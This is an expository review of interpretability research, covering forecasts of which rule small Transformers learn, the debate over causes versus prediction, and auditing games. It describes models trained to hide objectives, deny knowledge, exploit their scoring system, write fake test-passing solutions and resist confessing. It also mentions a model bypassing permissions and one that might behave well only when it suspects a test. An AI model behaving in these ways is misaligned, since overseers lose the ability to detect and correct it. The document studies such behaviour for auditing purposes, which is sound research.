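The rules disagree about the string)( because it has two brackets of each kind in the wrong order.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The total is zero, so a network that counts accepts the string. But the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, so a network that follows the nesting rule rejects it.

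Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 networks learned to classify such strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy on these familiar strings therefore could not show how they would differ on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and three rejected every string. The rest accepted some and rejected others. Eighteen single-layer networks used neither rule on these strings and accepted any that began with an opening bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

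### Attention heads that predict the rule

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule by examining where each attention head attends from the end of a string. Position 3 in the example is a "violation" because closing brackets outnumber opening ones there. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both.

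No single-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires, but only 68 per cent of those that rejected more than half had such a head.

A forecast from internal structure is only worth making if it is more accurate than easier ones. Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, so Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule from the training settings alone. They tested each method on networks it had not been fitted to.

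| Information used | AUC-ROC, settings seen before | AUC-ROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a network was unnecessary when other networks with the same settings were available for comparison. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but hierarchical heads still helped. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than hierarchical heads without any reference to nesting, so the forecast's accuracy did not depend on the human-readable interpretation. The advantage of using hierarchical heads is that people can understand why the forecast might work.

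### When removing the sign strengthens the rule

Almost all the hierarchical heads were of two types. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only when the string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to the other positions. The unfamiliar strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so sign-matching heads normally attend to non-violations in them. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule.

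Li and colleagues then flattened the attention in each network, making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings, as expected if these heads help to carry out the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads instead improved, so these heads seem to have suppressed the rule even though they predicted its presence. To check whether other heads were responsible, the researchers also ablated heads one at a time and found the same pattern with smaller effects.

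This reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it depends on classifying heads by what they do on the unfamiliar strings, while a real forecast has to classify them by what they do on familiar ones. When Li and colleagues did that, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but most of the heads behind the successful forecast may well have supported the rule.

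The more serious problem for causal methods is that ablation had different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often greatly changed the response to unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects across networks was only 0.24, so ablating heads on familiar strings would have revealed little about what those heads do on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

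### Forming English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast on 79 larger Transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. One rule for doing this moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules gave the same question for every training sentence, because the main clause's auxiliary always came first. They differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the hierarchical rule turns into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the other rule turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?".

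Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that put more than 20 per cent of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76 per cent followed the hierarchical rule, and 85 per cent of all the models that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The head therefore adds some information, but much less than the 76 per cent might suggest. Its AUC-ROC on models left out of the fitting was also 0.76.

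Unlike ablating the sign-matching heads, ablating these heads had little effect, changing the models' use of the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point on average. It is also unclear whether these heads detect grammar at all. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that just looks for the first auxiliary would qualify too.

### The case for causes

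A correlation between an internal pattern and a behaviour lasts only as long as whatever connects them. Suppose a developer changed the training data so that hierarchical heads also formed in networks that count. The forecast would fail without warning, and someone who knew only the correlation could not have predicted which changes would break it. The Titius–Bode rule had the same weakness, as it matched Uranus's distance from the Sun but not Neptune's.

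Some researchers now advocate "pragmatic interpretability", which means improving methods against measurable goals without insisting on an explanation of the model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that this can work, but argue that causal inference is needed to specify when such successes should carry over to new conditions. They give the example of a method that learns from texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. However well it performs on those texts, it can't separate the two, so it may fail when one changes without the other.

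Anyone who wants to change a model also needs causal knowledge. A developer cannot strengthen the nesting rule through a head that is only correlated with it, and amplifying a sign-matching head might weaken the rule. Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own from their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

### The case for prediction

Li and colleagues reply that a causal result from familiar inputs also has to carry over to unfamiliar ones, and their correlation of 0.24 suggests that it may not. On this view, a successful intervention does not guarantee reliable prediction, so researchers should test predictions directly on new inputs. Li and colleagues compare the goal to the tolerances of an engineered instrument. Users can rely on tested tolerances to know where the instrument may fail, even if they do not know why.

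Interventions can mislead. Editing a gene can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so cells with defective p53 are more likely to survive editing. Researchers who compare the surviving cells with unedited ones may then attribute the effects of defective p53 to the edited gene. Ablation in a neural network carries a similar risk of side effects.

Li and colleagues hold a form of instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is a tool for predicting observations and need not describe what is really there. They cite Duhem as a source for this view. They consider "this network represents nesting" a useful hypothesis if it predicts the network's answers, even if no single part of the network carries out the rule.

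This is a good reason to judge explanations by their predictions, but a weaker reason to ignore causes. An instrument's tolerances come from tests under the conditions in which it will be used, whereas forecasts about unfamiliar inputs are most valuable where nobody has been able to run tests. In those cases, the only reason to trust a correlation is some idea of why it should continue to hold.

### One model or many

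The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model. Its parameters are the same for every prompt, so whatever makes one answer right and another wrong has to act through the activations that produce the answer. A feature that plays no part in producing the answer can still be correlated with success, but a change in the prompts may easily break that correlation.

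Li and colleagues compared many models, which differ because of their training. If the conditions that lead a network to learn nesting also tend to produce sign-matching heads, the heads are a marker of how training went. Ablating a head after training would then remove the marker without undoing the training. Similarly, red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, presumably because the same inherited difference affects both, and dyeing the hair would not change the response.

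The methods also require different information. Counterfactual simulation uses the model's activations on the unfamiliar prompt, when the model can already give the answer being judged. The bracket forecast uses only familiar strings and predicts a general rule, but not which individual strings a network will get wrong.

Neither study tested both approaches on the same networks, but the 180 deeper bracket networks would be a good place to do so. An experimenter could use ablation on familiar strings to select the heads that matter most, then check whether those heads predict the rule for unfamiliar strings better than attention patterns do. If they predicted it no better, the causal standard would have failed where it could be expected to help.

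### Consistency and readability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses causal measurements to test whether a model solves related problems with the same components. Sun divided addition problems for Google's Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number. For each group, he ablated the model's more than 79,000 connections and ranked them by importance. The rankings differed considerably between problems with the longer number first and those with the longer number second. Accuracy also differed between the two kinds, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers should make no difference. This suggests that inconsistent internal processing is a warning sign, even to someone who does not know what the components compute. But Sun measured the circuits and the accuracy on the same kinds of problem,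 so this part of his study did not forecast performance on unfamiliar ones.

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) applies a similar idea to single answers. It defines an answer's uncertainty by the smallest internal intervention that would change the answer. As with counterfactual simulation, a fragile computation is evidence against the answer, though a wrong answer can also be hard to change.

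*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) provides evidence that information can be readable inside a model before it affects behaviour. The study examined six Pythia models at eight points in training. By step 1,000, probes could read the variable needed for each task with an AUC-ROC of at least 0.99. At that point, the largest model's own answers were close to chance (0.524), and they reached 0.909 only at the end of training. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. The models may not have been using the information, or the intervention may have been too simple, since it changed only one place in the network. Either way, a probe that reads the right answer does not necessarily predict what the model will answer.

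### What would change in a large deployed model

The bracket networks had at most 153,000 parameters, so Li and colleagues could train hundreds of them to learn which internal patterns accompany which behaviour. Developers can't do this with a large language model. The researchers also knew in advance which two rules to look for and could write strings to distinguish them. People often don't know which rules a deployed model might be following until it fails.

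Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but someone has to understand that model's mechanism well enough to choose the variable. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model, because it would have needed too much compute. Their test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while wrong answers may be rare in use. If 2 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, and a method flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the right ones, then out of 1,000 answers it would flag 18 wrong ones and 98 right ones, so only about one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

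A competition now under way, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026), applies the question to stronger models. Entrants predict whether a model that correctly solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. The organisers turn each problem into a template, for example a triangle whose side lengths can vary, and generate new versions from it. They count a solution as fragile if the model fails on most of the new versions. The test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models.

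In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's 8-point margin over guessing barely exceeded its uncertainty of 7.5 points. Neither baseline uses a known mechanism, so these results don't show how well a causal method would do. The organisers plan to present the results in December 2026. Entrants may use any combination of activations and output probabilities, so a high score will support mechanistic explanations only if the winning method uses one and does worse without it.

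## Scoring explanations against withheld experiments and planted behaviours

The organisers of the AIMO challenge can grade every forecast because they run the altered problems themselves and withhold the results from the entrants. Researchers can grade interpretability methods in a similar way if they have an answer key that the method did not supply. They can plant a behaviour in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance, or they can run experiments on an ordinary model, withhold the results, and see whether the method helps anyone predict them. Tools that read activations have often helped investigators find planted behaviours, but in a 2026 test on behaviours that nobody had planted, the same kinds of tool didn't help at all.

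### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can check an explanation most completely when they have written the network's algorithm themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the parameters of a Transformer. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are x. An MLP marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method that explains this network correctly should find the marking in that MLP and the averaging in that head.

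Compiled networks give each variable its own place in the activations, so a method could succeed on them and fail on a trained network whose features overlap. InterpBench, a collection released in 2024, instead uses networks trained to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and to be unaffected by changes to components outside the intended circuit. Their parameters look more like those of an ordinary network, but it is less certain which algorithm each one implements. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms can both pass interchange intervention tests perfectly on the same network, so a method that finds an unintended algorithm is not necessarily wrong.

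### Hidden objectives and secrets

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden objective or quirk, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Their findings can be checked in less detail than an explanation of a Tracr model, because the first team knows which behaviour it planted but not how the model carries it out.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then ran a game in which four teams of investigators tried to find this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. But games with human players are slow, and nobody can play the same one again after learning the answer, so later researchers replaced the players with language models.

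Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- User Gender models answer as if they know whether the user is a man or a woman, but deny knowing.
- Secret Side Constraint models obey an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it.

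A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without extra information. Some of this information came from activations. The logit lens, for instance, converts an activation from a middle layer into scores for the next token, as if the network ended there. Other methods used only text. In prefilling, the experimenter writes the start of a reply for the model that holds the secret, such as "My secret is:", and lets that model finish it.

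When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling methods let the auditor find it more than 90 per cent of the time for the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models. Activation tools also helped, but less. No method worked well on the Taboo models. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment.

On ordinary prompts, activation tools improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the models before their secret training. This didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from what the models had learned in that training, not just from giving the auditor more to read.

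### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed a more general tool. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about the activations of another model. The experimenter gives it a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", along with some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, an activation v from the model under study is added to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

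new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two activations, so the added part always has the same length as h.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the ones the activations came from. None of the examples involves a model that withholds information. Yet the oracle named the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier activation tool. It found the encoded instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent.

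An oracle can answer correctly without finding anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. This can't easily explain the Taboo results, because the text didn't reveal the word. But when the text contains the answer, using the oracle may be no more useful than reading the text.

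### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised confessions.

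The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The effect of adding an activation tool depended on how the investigated model had been trained.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success with an activation tool |
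|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

The best tool used only text and reached 58.0 per cent. A second language model wrote many unfinished passages for the target to continue, and the investigator received all the results. When the investigator was left to write its own passages, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it did not try to write any. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from trying many varied prompts.

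Activation tools sometimes gave the investigator a useful lead. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the text tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing fake solutions that pass only the listed tests. Sparse-autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The result of an auditing game therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator, and a poor result may mean only that the investigator failed to use good evidence.

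### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to planted behaviours is that they may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with their originals. They ran both on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

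difference = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

Although the texts were random, the averages showed what the fine-tuning had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding this difference to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke with text about cake baking.

A language model given such results identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models, after asking each at most five questions. Without the results, it did so for 39 per cent, with up to fifty questions.

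Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they restored the original activation along the direction of the difference. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the model also learned the planted facts less well.

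Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. They had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, and activation tools were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. The results above come from models trained with ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data.

Even with mixing, some planted behaviours are easier to find than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find with activation tools in some models than in others.

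Quirks blended into a model's original training data were often harder to detect than those added afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies. Otherwise, no training method made detection consistently easier or harder across quirks, tools and base models. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted, and nobody knows which method best imitates how unwanted behaviours arise by accident.

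### Turning experiments into an answer key

When nobody planted a behaviour, its cause is unknown, but researchers can still find out what happens when they change the prompt. *Counterfactual simulatability*, a standard that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, judges an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's response to altered inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that produces such tests automatically, in four steps:

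1. *Sample*. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen*. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. *Investigate*. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
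4. *Verify*. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only the better-supported investigations are kept.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the top of the range, which would make the range 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. It seems to have relied on the ordinary meanings of "max" and "min", although they don't describe what this function does.

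CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE leaves out anything in between.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake | Change | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
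| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 points | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 points | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

The gap between the thresholds is useful because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. If two rates are both near 50 per cent, the standard error of their difference is about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 points could easily be a true change of 20 or 40. Leaving out the claims that fall between the thresholds removes those most likely to be labelled wrongly.

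### Why the outcome is the label

The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't use it as the answer key. These explanations are written by a language model and, though often persuasive, may be incomplete or partly wrong. For example, "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" omits that the mistake depends on the two names together. Replacing only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17 per cent, and replacing only "min" reduced it to about 7 per cent.

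The measured rates do not depend on the agent's theory. Renaming the parameters would have had the same effect even if the agent had tried it for a bad reason. The labels still depend on the yes-or-no question and on the model that applies it. The agent's choice of edits determines which claims the test can cover, and it makes the test harder because the false claims are ideas the agent thought promising enough to try.

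### Three tools and no improvement

The predictor in the main experiment was a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of three activation tools up to five times. These were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which is trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had been useful in earlier audits.

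They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC (0.5 for guessing). For 1,294 claims about Gemma, they also tried predictors from two other companies.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

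None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also gave Opus no advantage on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries, showing more activations, or trying to improve the instructions for using the tools made no clear difference.

The tools changed some of the predictors' answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out overall. In one case, Gemma was supposed to look up the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and chose a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. xQc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder described the activations as being about famous streamers. This led the predictor to predict wrongly that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases, a tool corrected a wrong prediction.

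Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but said that one caused the other for only three claims. Weaker clues in favour of the claim appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Such a clue has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (0.47/0.30), which would raise a probability from 50 to 61 per cent. But most of this information was already in the conversation, so adding the clues to the predictor's own estimate improved the AUC-ROC by only 0.001.

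This may also explain why the tools do better in auditing games. If a Taboo model's activations represent "gold" when nobody has mentioned gold, the word stands out. In CHIVE, the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, and the predictor has to determine whether it matters. Karvonen and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits what Minder and colleagues found about narrow training.

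### What the test left out

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out activation patching and steering (adding a direction to the activations) because these could approximate the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the kind of evidence that supports most circuits. The test measured whether a tool's output helps a predictor who already has the conversation. It did not measure whether a circuit is real, since someone could describe a circuit correctly without knowing which of several edits would affect it.

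The claims were also selected. Filters reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294 by removing those with a vague cause, an effect that did not reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered claims either. But every behaviour in both sets came from a search for causes that someone can edit in a prompt. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

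In an online summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic uses activation tools in these reports to support claims about how a model saw its own actions, for example that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, and nobody has run the experiment that would test this. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such claims as suggestive, and find it useful to separate what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

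A commenter called Sam, apparently the co-author Samuel Marks, calls the test fair and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where experiments on prompts are difficult. For example, a model might avoid causing serious harm because it suspects it is being tested. An experimenter would have to build a scenario realistic enough to remove that suspicion, which is hard. His argument is reasonable, but in such cases there is also no known answer to check the tool against.

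Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of activation tools, that they suggest causes people would not otherwise consider. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

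### Training models on the outcomes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed Qwen3-8B one of its own conversations, followed by a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They did the same with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Each model trained on roughly 40,000 claims.

Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour in new conversations, including some from a source they had not trained on. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversations. They also improved on a test unlike anything in the training data, in which a user describes a dispute, gives an opinion about who is at fault, and asks the model to judge. The models had to predict whether their verdict would change if the user's opinion were removed.

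Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

The improvement does not seem to come from the models examining their own activations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found, in a narrower test of the same two models with planted hints, that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. It is unclear why the results differ.

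Training the models to write full explanations of their behaviour was less successful. The explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident claims about the effects of specific edits, and these claims were often wrong.
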